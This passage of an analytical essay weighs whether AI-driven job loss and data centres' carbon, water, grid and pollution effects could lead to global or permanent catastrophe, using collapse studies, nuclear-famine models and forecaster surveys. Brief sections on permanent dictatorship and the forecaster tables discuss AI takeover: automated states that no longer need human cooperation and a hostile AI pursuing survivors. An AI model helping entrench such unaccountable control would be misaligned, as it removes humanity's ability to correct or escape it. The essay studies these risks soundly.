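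Kemp and colleagues argued for studying how likely civilisation is to collapse and at what temperature, but they didn't estimate either. In a published reply, Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie objected that the paper relied on scenarios with implausibly high emissions, and that exaggerating the danger does harm too. Kemp's group answered that high warming doesn't require such emissions, because the climate may be more sensitive than the central estimates suggest. Both points are fair, because emissions have turned out lower than the worst scenarios assumed, but the response of the climate, and especially of societies, is still uncertain.

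Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at about 1 in 1,000 over the next century. He thought even extreme warming would leave large parts of the world habitable, and his estimate mainly reflects what scientists might have missed. In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he said the risk had fallen, partly because the highest emissions now look less likely. He also considers climate change a risk factor, since a hotter and poorer world might be more prone to war.

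Data centres could cause very little of the warming that worries these writers. Going from 1.4°C to 2.4°C means another 1°C, and the 0.004°C from data centres would be 0.4% of that, or 4% in the tenfold case. Raising the total from 2.4°C to 3°C would take about 1,300 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Data centres would need some 3,800 years to emit that much at 0.35 billion tonnes a year, or 380 years at ten times that rate.

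If the whole of Ord's 1 in 1,000 came from future warming and the danger rose in proportion to it, data centres would be responsible for about 4 in a million, or 4 in 100,000 in the tenfold case. The danger probably doesn't rise in proportion, because the climate may have tipping points, temperatures beyond which an ice sheet or a forest goes on shrinking by itself. If one of them lies between 1.5°C and 3°C, with every temperature in that range equally likely, an extra 0.004°C has about a 0.3% chance of crossing it, and an extra 0.04°C almost 3%. Those odds aren't trivial, given how much damage the loss of an ice sheet would do, but other emissions would have caused nearly all the warming that led to the tipping point.

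AI could more plausibly make climate change much worse by weakening climate policy. The IEA finds that energy policy and technology matter far more to future demand than any growth from AI. If governments weakened their climate policies in the hurry to power data centres, and world emissions were 10% higher as a result, that would add about 4 billion tonnes a year, more than data centres emit in the tenfold case. Something like this may be happening in the United States, where the Sierra Club blames the shift to gas largely on the Trump administration's attempts to block wind and solar projects. It isn't yet visible worldwide, and Evans reports that global carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025.

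## Water, electricity supply and air pollution around data centres

The harm from data centres' water use, electricity demand and air pollution depends as much on place and time as on the total, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it is emitted. Data centres could use a very small share of the world's water and still leave a town short of it in summer. However, such local harms would have to spread to contribute to a catastrophe.

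### How a data centre uses water

A data centre has to get rid of the heat its computers produce. In a common design, air or liquid carries the heat from the chips to a loop of chilled water, and another loop takes it to a cooling tower outside. The tower sprays the warm water through moving air. Some of the water evaporates, which cools the rest, and the operator has to replace the water that evaporated.

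The alternative is a dry cooler, which works like a car radiator and evaporates no water. It usually needs more electricity, especially on hot days. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, cite technology companies' figures that water-cooled data centres use 25–35% less electricity than air-cooled ones. Newer AI equipment may reduce this trade-off between water and electricity. If the liquid that cools the chips can be as warm as 45°C, a dry cooler can work in outside air of up to about 40°C, according to Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*. Masanet also warns that "closed-loop" cooling, which companies often advertise, can still use water, because the loop around the chips may be sealed while a tower outside evaporates water.

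Data centres also use water indirectly, through the electricity they buy. Most coal, gas and nuclear power stations need water to cool their steam, and reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams lose water through evaporation.

Estimates differ partly because some count water withdrawn and others count water consumed. Withdrawal is all the water taken from a river, an aquifer or the mains. Consumption is the part that doesn't go back, usually because it has evaporated. Data centres consume about 75% of the water they withdraw, compared with about 12% for other users of American public supplies, so less of what they take is returned for people downstream to use.

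### How much water data centres use

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2025) estimates that American data centres consumed 66 billion litres on site in 2023. It puts the water consumed at power stations at nearly 800 billion litres, 12 times as much:

176 billion kWh × 4.52 litres per kWh ≈ 800 billion litres

*Environmental impact and net-zero pathways for sustainable artificial intelligence servers* (Xiao, Fuso Nerini and colleagues, 2025) covers only AI servers in the United States. It projects a water footprint of 731 to 1,125 billion litres a year between 2024 and 2030, 71% of it off site. The best available practices could cut that by up to 86%. Han and colleagues, who counted only on-site cooling, estimate that data centres could withdraw 300 to 570 billion litres in 2030. That would be 0.6–1.1% of all withdrawals by American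 public water systems, but 4–7% of their consumption.

The highest global figures come from the United Nations University, which estimates that data centres consumed 4.5 trillion litres in 2025, as Tech Wire Asia (2026) reports. The university expects 9.3 trillion in 2030, according to UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026). The energy research firm Rystad counts only cooling on site and gets 222 billion litres for 2025, rising to as much as 644 billion in 2030, according to Down To Earth. People withdraw about 4,000 trillion litres of fresh water a year, mostly for irrigation, so the university's figure for 2025 amounts to

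4.5 trillion ÷ 4,000 trillion ≈ 0.11%

| Water used by the world's data centres | Trillion litres a year | Compared with all freshwater withdrawals |
|---|---|---|
| On site, 2025 | 0.22 | 0.006% |
| On site, 2030, high estimate | 0.64 | 0.02% |
| Including electricity, 2025 | 4.5 | 0.11% |
| Including electricity, 2030 | 9.3 | 0.23% |

This comparison slightly understates data centres' share of water use, because it compares the water they consume with all the water withdrawn. But even if only a third of all withdrawn water is consumed, data centres' share of consumption in 2030 would be 0.7%.

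The UN University says that 9.3 trillion litres would meet the basic domestic needs of all 1.3 billion people in sub-Saharan Africa for a year. That is only about 20 litres per person per day. An average American home uses more than 500 litres a day indoors.

All these totals are rough. Masanet found that an estimate for the United States could change about 24-fold depending on the method. Much of the variation comes from how researchers count the water used by hydropower. American hydropower consumes 84 litres per kilowatt-hour if they attribute all the evaporation from reservoirs to power generation, but only about four if they subtract what would have evaporated without the dams and divide the rest between power and the reservoirs' other uses, such as irrigation. Still, even if the UN University's forecast for 2030 were ten times too low, data centres would use the equivalent of only 2.3%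 of the world's water withdrawals.

### Why a small share can still cause a shortage

The Dalles is a city of about 16,000 people in a dry part of Oregon. In 2021, Google's data centres there used about 1.3 billion litres of water, 29% of the city's total, according to records the city released after a legal fight with a newspaper. That was about 0.00003% of the world's water withdrawals.

Annual totals also don't show water use on the hottest days, when cooling towers evaporate the most and demand from other customers rises too. A typical customer's peak use is 1.5 to 2.5 times its average. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) gives the example of a Microsoft site in Wisconsin with expected average use of 87,000 litres a day and a requested maximum of 2.6 million, about 30 times as much. The local utility has to build pipes and treatment plants for the peak, even if it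 lasts only a few days.

Many local water systems can't supply as much water as data centres need. When a developer asked Newton County in Georgia for 23 million litres a day, a representative of the water authority said, "we just don't have the water". Han and colleagues estimate that by 2030 American data centres could need 2.6 to 5.5 billion litres a day of new capacity, compared with the 3.8 billion that New York City uses. They value this capacity at $7 billion to $58 billion. Technology companies could afford that, but a new water source can take 20 years to develop.

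The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and most can't send water over long distances. A shortage in Georgia therefore doesn't drain reservoirs in Texas, but little water from Texas can be sent to relieve it. But users of the same river or aquifer can run short together, so the damage could extend across a river basin.

People can also easily blame data centres for shortages they didn't cause. UNRIC mentions Google's plans for a data centre in Uruguay, which coincided with a drought in 2023, when Montevideo's tap water became unsafe to drink. Google hadn't built the data centre yet, so it can't have used up the water. After protests, the company switched to an air-cooled design.

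### When data centres disconnect

Power stations have to produce as much electricity as customers use, second by second. If a lot of demand suddenly disappears, the generators speed up and the voltage rises. This can damage equipment or cause more of it to disconnect.

Something like this happened in northern Virginia on 10 July 2024. According to *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a review by NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, a device protecting a high-voltage line from lightning failed. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to reconnect the line, and the voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds, each time for less than a tenth of a second. Many data centres had systems that counted the dips and switched to backup power after three within a minute. These data centres stayed on backup power until staff reconnected them to the grid by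 hand.

Demand suddenly fell by about 1,500 megawatts (MW), more than a typical nuclear reactor produces. The voltage rose to 7% above normal and operators had to lower it, but NERC found that neither voltage nor frequency reached a dangerous level. It warned that the risk would grow with the number of data centres.

On 22 July 2026, a fault on another Virginian power line caused data centres using almost 3,000 MW to disconnect from the grid. This pushed up the voltage, which caused a second group using about 1,100 MW to disconnect too. PJM, which runs the grid for 13 states and Washington, DC, saw total demand fall by nearly 4%. This was a small example of the cascades that Kasirzadeh describes, but it stopped quickly. PJM brought supply and demand back within the required limits in nine minutes and reported no significant effect on reliability.

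The largest disconnection had grown about 2.5-fold in two years, but the problem looks fixable. PJM thinks the data centres are too sensitive to brief voltage dips, and wind and solar farms once had a similar problem. Federal regulators have ordered NERC to write binding rules for large computing sites. The requirement to stay connected through a dip isn't due until 2027, so the number of sensitive data centres may grow in the meantime.

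AI data centres can also strain a grid while they are connected. Thousands of chips training a model calculate at the same time, then pause to exchange results. The IEA says this can make a data centre's power use swing by more than half of its capacity within a second. For a one-gigawatt site, that is like switching a medium-sized power station on and off. Batteries at the site can absorb the swings, and the IEA expects data centres to have 20–25 GW of them by 2030.

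### Shortages of generating capacity

The slower danger is that demand for electricity will outgrow supply. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) projects that data centres will use 11.8% of American electricity in 2030, up from 4.7% in 2024, and account for a third of the growth in demand. NERC's 2025 long-term assessment forecasts that summer peak demand will rise by 224 GW in ten years, mostly because of data centres. It finds that more than half of the areas it covers could run short of power at times, particularly in extreme weather.

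When electricity runs short, operators cut off some customers to stop the whole grid from failing. In February 2021 a severe cold spell shut down many power stations in Texas, and more than 4 million homes and businesses lost electricity. At least 246 people died in the storm, many of them from the cold. Much more demand from data centres would make another shortage more likely, although they didn't cause that one.

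Data centres could also help prevent a blackout, because most have their own generators and some can postpone work such as training a model. Texas passed a law in 2025 that lets the grid operator cut off new data centres in an emergency before it cuts off homes.

### Deaths from air pollution

Power stations and diesel generators emit fine particles, and gases that form more particles in the air. These particles cause heart and lung disease. *Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024), first released as *The Unpaid Toll*, estimates that pollution linked to American data centres caused 433 deaths in 2023 and will cause up to 1,262 in 2028 if data centres grow quickly.

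The researchers assigned data centres a share of each region's power-station pollution equal to their share of its electricity use. They added emissions from backup generators, which they assumed to be a tenth of what permits allow. They then used a screening model from the US Environmental Protection Agency to estimate where the pollution would travel and how many people it would kill. Power stations accounted for 401 of the estimated 433 deaths in 2023. The cost per household in the worst-affected county was about seven times the national average.

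These deaths are modelled estimates and can't be traced to individual patients. The model's pollution forecasts reflect regulations as of May 2018, so they may misstate how clean power stations are now. Assigning a data centre a share of its region's existing pollution also doesn't show what would change if it closed. The true effect would be larger if the extra demand kept an old coal plant open, or smaller if a company paid for a new solar farm. The paper describes its results as a first approximation and the national impact as "modest". Its highest estimate for 2028 is a little over 1% of the roughly 94,000 American deaths that the World Health Organization attributed to outdoor air pollution in 2019.

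In Southaven, Mississippi, gas turbines with a capacity of about 1.8 GW power SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre. In *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used satellite measurements to compare nitrogen dioxide within 5 km of the turbines with levels 10–20 km away. From April to July 2026, the difference rose by about half of the earlier local level, compared with the same days and hours in the two previous years. This was the most unusual increase among 656 urban locations. The pollution followed the wind and grew as the company added turbines.

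Qiang and colleagues estimate that the turbines cause about 4.4 deaths a year, or 8.5 if they use a more recent study of how particles affect health. Neither figure includes asthma or the particles that the turbines emit directly. Nearly all the harm comes from turbines without catalytic filters. Mississippi doesn't require filters on these turbines because it classes them as temporary. On a new turbine that runs for 30 years, a filter would prevent damage worth about one and a half times its cost.

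If developers built all 189 GW of gas power in development for American data centres, and every plant was as harmful as Southaven's, they would cause roughly 600 to 1,100 deaths a year. For a global worst case, suppose all the electricity data centres are expected to use in 2030 came from coal. A common estimate for European coal power is 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, so

950 TWh × 25 deaths per TWh ≈ 24,000 deaths a year

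Plants with poor filters near large Asian cities might kill several times as many. Even at that rate, deaths would take a century or more to reach the 10-million threshold for a global catastrophe, and one year's deaths don't make the next year's more likely.

### Who pays for the electricity

New demand can push electricity prices up or down. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 TWh a year, so its fixed costs are 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a data centre buys another 2 TWh and the existing grid can supply it, that figure falls to 8.3 cents. If the utility has to spend an extra $400 million a year on new lines and power stations, the figure rises to 11.7 cents unless the data centre pays the difference.

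Ryan Wiser and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2024, American states where electricity demand grew faster tended to have smaller price rises. But the grid operator PJM, whose supplies are tight, had to pay power stations over nine times as much to be available in 2025–26 as in the year before. Its independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost to data centres. That is about $140 for each of the 67 million people PJM serves, though businesses pay part of it. A poor family would notice such an increase, and a government can largely prevent it by charging data centres for the equipment they need.

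### Does local refusal reduce the harm?

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres in ten states, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, the news site Capital B reports. Opponents mentioned water, air pollution and electricity bills. American officials have introduced more than 120 local, state and federal policies on data centres' water use since January 2025, according to Masanet.

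A town that refuses a data centre protects itself, but the company may build somewhere else. The move changes carbon dioxide emissions only if the new site has cleaner or dirtier electricity. It can reduce the harm to water supplies, though, because a data centre that would drain a desert town's supply may have little effect on a large river.

A company can also stay in the same place and replace one kind of harm with another. If a town refuses to supply water, the company can use dry cooling, which adds to the load on the grid. Ireland's grid operator has paused new connections around Dublin until 2028, and some developers there have arranged to burn gas on site instead, which pollutes the air.

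Local votes also leave out many of the people affected. Mississippi authorised the Southaven turbines, yet 82% of the estimated deaths are in other states. Two-thirds of the people in the most polluted area live across the border in Tennessee, so they couldn't have voted against the turbines in a Mississippi referendum. Even where a town votes no, its residents can still be exposed to pollution from a neighbouring town.

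Refusals reduce the total only if they leave companies short of sites or make building much slower and more expensive. Forty-one measures are few in a country with thousands of towns and counties, but state or national rules could have that effect. Companies might then build abroad, possibly in places with weaker rules, so stricter standards for water, filters and grid connections would probably prevent more harm than scattered bans.

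### How far a failure could spread

Water shortages can affect a river basin and air pollution can cross several states, but blackouts can spread much further. Virginia is on a grid that runs from the Atlantic to the Great Plains and into Canada, and part of that grid failed in the 2003 blackout. In April 2025, a voltage surge made power stations across Spain and Portugal disconnect one after another, and both countries lost power. Voltage also rises when data centres suddenly disconnect from the grid, so a similar cascade is conceivable in the eastern United States.

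A cascade of this kind stops at the edge of the grid. The western United States and Texas have separate grids, and Virginia has no electrical connection to Europe or China. The largest blackout on record hit northern and eastern India in July 2012 and affected more than 600 million people, but most had power again within a day. A failure that destroyed many large transformers would last much longer, because manufacturers can take years to replace them, but protective equipment normally disconnects transformers before they are damaged.

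A long regional blackout could disrupt services in other countries once data centres' backup generators ran out of fuel. In October 2025 a software fault at Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted banks, apps and government websites in several countries for much of a day. The more hospitals, payment systems and power companies depend on AI that runs in a few places, the more damage such an outage would do abroad.

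A heatwave could also bring all of these problems at once. Cooling towers would need the most water just as reservoirs ran low. If the water utility restricted supply, data centres that could switch to dry coolers would draw more power from a grid already strained by air conditioning. If the grid then failed, thousands of diesel generators would start. In an extreme case that Han, Wu and colleagues cite, generators in northern Virginia could emit more than half as much nitrogen oxide during a long outage as all the region's sources, including data centres, normally emit in a year. Many people could die, particularly if homes lost air conditioning for days.

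That would be a regional disaster. A blackout across three continents, as in Kasirzadeh's scenario, would require several separate grids to fail at the same time. A cyberattack might cause this, perhaps by switching off large data centres around the world together, but ordinary growth in data centres' use of water and electricity would not.

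## Whether a collapse could become permanent

If mass unemployment or a shortage helped bring down states and trade around the world, billions of people might die. The collapse would be an existential catastrophe only if the survivors also died out or could never rebuild.

### How few survivors it would take

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, Luisa Rodriguez (2020) considered three hypothetical disasters. The first kills half the world's people but leaves buildings and the climate intact. The second kills 90%, wrecks infrastructure and cools the planet, as a nuclear war might. The third kills 99.99%. She also estimated the point at which extinction would become more likely than not.

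| Killed at first | Survivors | Chance of extinction within about a generation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Fairly unlikely |
| 99.999–99.9999% | 80,000–8,000 | Passes 50% somewhere in this range |

About 100 to 1,000 people could repopulate the Earth, if they included enough of each sex. Rodriguez expects far more than that to survive, partly because between 1 and 2 billion people are subsistence farmers, who grow food mainly for themselves. If a disaster killed half of them and only a tenth of the rest could keep farming, that would still leave at least 50 million farmers.

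Other survivors would have what she calls a grace period. Shops and warehouses would still hold food, cars would still have fuel, and libraries would have books on farming. These supplies would last billions of people a year at most, and she expects violent fighting over them. Once the population had fallen to hundreds of millions or fewer, the supplies might last up to a decade, which would give people time to learn to farm.

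Living off the land is hard to learn. In the 1840s more than 100 well-equipped men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, where Inuit had lived for centuries. Rodriguez replies that survivors today would have lighters, knives, tarpaulins and written instructions. She found that a popular survival handbook contains almost all the knowledge such expeditions lacked. Reading about seal hunting isn't enough to make someone good at it, but only some groups of survivors would have to succeed.

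She illustrates this with 8 million survivors in 800 groups of 10,000. Even if each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them would is

0.99⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.03%, or about 1 in 3,000

This assumes that the groups' fates are independent, and Rodriguez warns that the true figure is higher if they are linked. For instance, a 10% chance of a new disease that killed every group would make the chance of extinction at least 10%, however many groups there were.

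She calls her analysis a first attempt, and she spent only an hour or two on whether violence would wipe out the survivors of the first disaster. She also considers only extinction. If a few million farmers survived but never regained modern medicine or industry, humanity would have avoided extinction but might still have lost most of its future.

### Could the survivors rebuild?

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that recovery is likely even after an enormous loss of life. If 99% of people died, about 80 million would be left, roughly as many as were alive in 2500 BC. Unlike Bronze Age farmers, the survivors would have machines they could take apart and copy, and probably some engineers and chemists.

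Europe's recovery from the Black Death is encouraging. The plague killed between a quarter and half of all Europeans in the fourteenth century, and the population took about two centuries to recover, but technology and the economy kept developing. Wismayer notes in *Humanity's Endgame* that the plague eventually reduced inequality and hastened the end of feudalism.

But the plague killed people without destroying their fields, mills or ploughs, and most of the survivors already knew how to farm. It is therefore better evidence that a society can survive losing half its people than that it can survive losing its electricity, fertiliser and trade. Hiroshima regained its population within about a decade of the atomic bomb, but it had help from the rest of Japan. Recovery can also be very slow. The city of Rome didn't exceed its ancient peak of about a million people until the 1930s, some 1,400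 years after the western empire fell.

MacAskill worries that survivors might not have enough coal to industrialise again. Britain industrialised with coal from shallow seams, and people have since burned much of the world's easily accessible supply. Making solar panels and nuclear reactors requires an industrial economy, so a society starting again might need fossil fuels first.

Scarce coal would probably slow recovery more than prevent it, though nobody has tried to industrialise without coal. Survivors could make iron with charcoal, as Brazil still does for some of its iron, salvage huge amounts of scrap steel from ruined cities, and repair some hydroelectric dams. Some coal also remains near the surface, where most American coal is still mined. Data centres are using up little of what is left. Even if coal supplied all the electricity they are expected to use in 2030, they would burn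 only about 5% of the coal the world now uses each year.

### Why a modern collapse could be worse

Luke Kemp, who led the *Climate Endgame* paper, studied the fall of hundreds of states for *Goliath's Curse* (2025). Many of those collapses were less terrible for ordinary people than their rulers' accounts suggest. People in the Mediterranean grew taller after the fall of Rome, for example, which is a sign of better health.

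Kemp doesn't expect that to happen next time. Carrington (2025), in *'Self-termination is most likely'*, reports his three reasons. Collapses bring surges of violence, and some states now have nuclear weapons. Most people now have specialised jobs and depend on global infrastructure, whereas their ancestors could return to farming or foraging. The shocks are also larger. Past climate changes that contributed to collapse were usually about 1°C and regional, while Kemp thinks the world now faces 3°C.

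These are good reasons to expect more deaths, and the second is especially strong for rich countries, where few people farm. They are weaker evidence on whether the loss would be permanent. Kemp's publisher describes a modern collapse as likely to be "long-lasting", which could mean several centuries. A reviewer of *Goliath's Curse* in Peace Magazine suggests that the book's section on the future is its weakest because past collapses are a poor guide to what comes next, which would also be true of the Black Death.

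Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in Routledge's *How Worlds Collapse*, thinks a collapse is unlikely to end in extinction or be permanent, though he rules out neither. He thinks the more important question is which political systems would dominate the recovered world. The first state to rebuild might use leftover nuclear weapons to conquer its neighbours. It would have to act fairly soon, because many warheads contain tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, half of which decays every 12 years. But a later society could learn to make new warheads and might destroy itself again.

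### Nuclear war as the bridge

The most plausible way for instability to kill hundreds of millions of people is through a war between nuclear states. Neither unemployment nor a data centre could kill that many directly, but mass unemployment might help reckless leaders win power, as the Depression did in Germany, or leave a government too weak to manage a crisis.

Scarcity could have a similar effect. India and Pakistan both depend on the Indus and its tributaries. In 2025, after gunmen killed tourists in Kashmir, India suspended the treaty that divides the water between them, a decision unrelated to data centres.

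Job loss or scarcity would be a risk factor for any such war, but nuclear weapons would cause the deaths, and the same war could start for unrelated reasons. According to extracts from Kemp's book in *A History of Societal Collapse* (2025), the world has come close to nuclear war at least a dozen times. Two of the best-known cases, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the Soviet false alarm of 1983, had nothing to do with unemployment.

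Hunger could kill many more people than the bombs. Burning cities might send soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. The soot would block sunlight for years, and harvests would fail in countries far from the fighting. In 2022 the climate scientist Lili Xia and her colleagues combined models of the climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how many people would starve.

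| War | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 weapons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, 500 weapons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, Russia and others, 4,400 weapons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The estimates are for a population of 6.7 billion, as in 2010. In the largest war, calories from major crops would fall by about 90% within four years. Xia's group assumed that countries would stop trading food and that people would eat half the grain that now feeds livestock.

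Their results depend heavily on how people respond. If everyone shared food equally, wasted none and ate all the crops now fed to animals, there would be enough for the whole world even after the war that produces 47 million tonnes of soot. Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024) find in *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine* that with continued trade and foods that need little sunlight, such as protein grown from microbes, the world could potentially feed itself even in the 150-million-tonne case.

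Trade may not continue after a collapse. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, find that the food trade withstands small shocks well but is vulnerable to large ones. Some countries might manage without trade. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines how the United States could feed itself with no outdoor crops and no imports. The country's large food reserves would feed people while it built factories for other foods. Most countries have neither the reserves nor the industry to do this.

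Other critics question how much soot would reach the stratosphere. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, finds that scientists know too little about how much material in a modern city would burn and how high the smoke would rise. It also finds that a country would be more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as Xia's. Uncertainty grows at each step from the explosions to the famine. The review includes no modelling of its own, so it gives no lower death tolls to replace Xia's.

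Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, explains that researchers at universities and civilian agencies generally expect severe cooling from a nuclear war, while scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons doubt it. He points out that the laboratories benefit from an aggressive nuclear policy, though he accepts that the uncertainties are real. A United Nations panel is expected to report on the subject in 2027.

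The bombs alone could kill enough people to pass the 10-million-death threshold for a global catastrophe. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) cites earlier estimates of tens to hundreds of millions of direct deaths. Killing a tenth of humanity would probably take a famine as well. But even Xia's worst case would leave about a billion people alive, more than the 800 million who survive Rodriguez's second disaster. Instability could therefore plausibly lead to mass death through nuclear war, but extinction is much less plausible.

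### A dictatorship that never ends

Humanity could also lose its future without a collapse, as in Ord's example of a totalitarian regime that takes over the whole world and never loses power.

Dictatorships have often fallen because people stopped obeying. Romania's army changed sides in December 1989, and in August 1991 Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building. Other regimes lost wars, or broke up when their leaders died. AI could prevent dictatorships from ending in several of these ways. A fully automated state would not need human soldiers or workers, and AI officials could keep carrying out a dead ruler's instructions.

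Kemp told the podcast The Great Simplification (2025) that rulers of early states could dominate others where food was easy to see, steal and store, where a small group could monopolise the best weapons, and where people had few ways to leave. Wismayer lists modern equivalents from Kemp's book, including data, autonomous drones and mass surveillance. Kemp calls one possible result the "Silicon Goliath", a future in which algorithms crush democracy and freedom.

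History also gives a reason to doubt that such a regime would be permanent. Kemp found that states become more likely to fall during their first 200 years and remain at high risk afterwards. But people ran all of those states, so the pattern might not hold for one run by machines.

Job loss would be more than a risk factor here, because it would free rulers from depending on the people they govern. For that to happen, machines would have to replace nearly everyone whose cooperation the state depended on. Unemployment of 20% wouldn't be enough, since the other 80% could still go on strike.

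Today's AI can search camera footage, read messages and help to steer drones, so it can already make an existing dictatorship harder to overthrow. But it can't replace all the people a dictator depends on. People still repair power lines, mine metals and maintain weapons, and the most advanced chips depend on suppliers in several countries, who could refuse to sell to the regime. A dictator who tried to do without them would soon run short of electricity and spare parts.

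A permanent dictatorship would need capable robots and AI reliable enough to run an army and a police force. It would also have to control the whole world or be safe from every foreign rival. That requires at least AGI, and probably something more capable, though not necessarily superintelligence.

### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on these risks in 2022. In it, 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, and 80 experts estimated the chances of catastrophe and extinction by 2100. The institute defined catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall to fewer than 5,000 people. The table gives the median answers. For AI and nuclear weapons, the expert figures come only from specialists in that subject.

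| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |
| AI | 2.1% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.07% | 0.55% |

Dividing the chance of extinction by the chance of catastrophe gives a rough idea of how likely each group thinks a catastrophe would be to end in extinction. For nuclear weapons, the result is about 2% for superforecasters and 7% for experts. For AI, it is 18% and 25%. The figures are probably higher for AI because a hostile AI could pursue the survivors, while a nuclear war would end. A disaster that began with job loss would be closer to the nuclear case, unless it helped a hostile AI take over.

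These forecasts predate ChatGPT. When the institute checked the short-term predictions in 2025, it found both groups had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at about 2%, and experts at about 9%. But people who did better on short-term questions didn't have consistently higher or lower estimates of long-term risk, so the results don't show which group to trust about extinction.

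Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* are higher for AI. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10 from AI that doesn't share human values and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. His definition is broader than the institute's, since it includes permanent ruin and permanent dictatorship. None of these figures is specifically about unemployment or data centres.

### Multiplying the chain

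A rough calculation shows how much the risk from job loss depends on each assumption. The table lists the five steps from a first harm to a permanent loss. Each percentage is the chance of a step if all the earlier ones have happened. The inputs are illustrative, but the range for the last step includes the forecasters' estimates of 2% and 7% for nuclear war.

| Step | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
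| Unemployment stays above 20% in many countries for years | 5% | 50% | 10 |
| The economic and political crisis spreads worldwide | 20% | 60% | 3 |
| Governments fail to contain it | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Nuclear war or a similar disaster follows | 2% | 20% | 10 |
| Humanity never recovers | 0.5% | 10% | 20 |
| **All five steps** | **0.00001%** | **0.3%** | **30,000** |

The result is 1 in 10 million with the low inputs and 3 in 1,000 with the high ones. The probability of the first four steps, which end in a global catastrophe, is 1 in 50,000 with the low inputs and 30 in 1,000 with the high ones. Even with the high inputs, a recoverable catastrophe is therefore much more likely than a permanent one.

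The last step affects the result most. It has the lowest probability in both columns and the widest range, so changing it alone from its low value to its high value makes the result 20 times larger. It also has the least direct evidence.

Estimating each step separately would be badly misleading if the steps had a common cause. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the world is fragile, with weak governments and hostile nuclear powers, and that each of five steps then has a 70% chance of happening. Otherwise the world is resilient, and each step has a 5% chance. The average chance of each step is 11.5%, and multiplying the averages gives

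0.115⁵ ≈ 0.002%

But the world is either fragile or resilient throughout, so the correct calculation is

(10% × 0.7⁵) + (90% × 0.05⁵) ≈ 1.7%

The true risk is more than 800 times higher than the simple multiplication gives, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the world is fragile.

The links between the steps can also lower the risk. Very high unemployment, the first step, might frighten governments into acting, as Jedlička's argument about backlash implies, and so make the third step less likely.

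Sienicki and Sienicki warn against calculating every kind of AI risk with the same multiplication, because different dangers involve different steps. A permanent dictatorship, for example, could skip the fourth step. Its probability has to be added separately, and depends much more on how capable AI becomes than on whether survivors could find coal or learn to farm.
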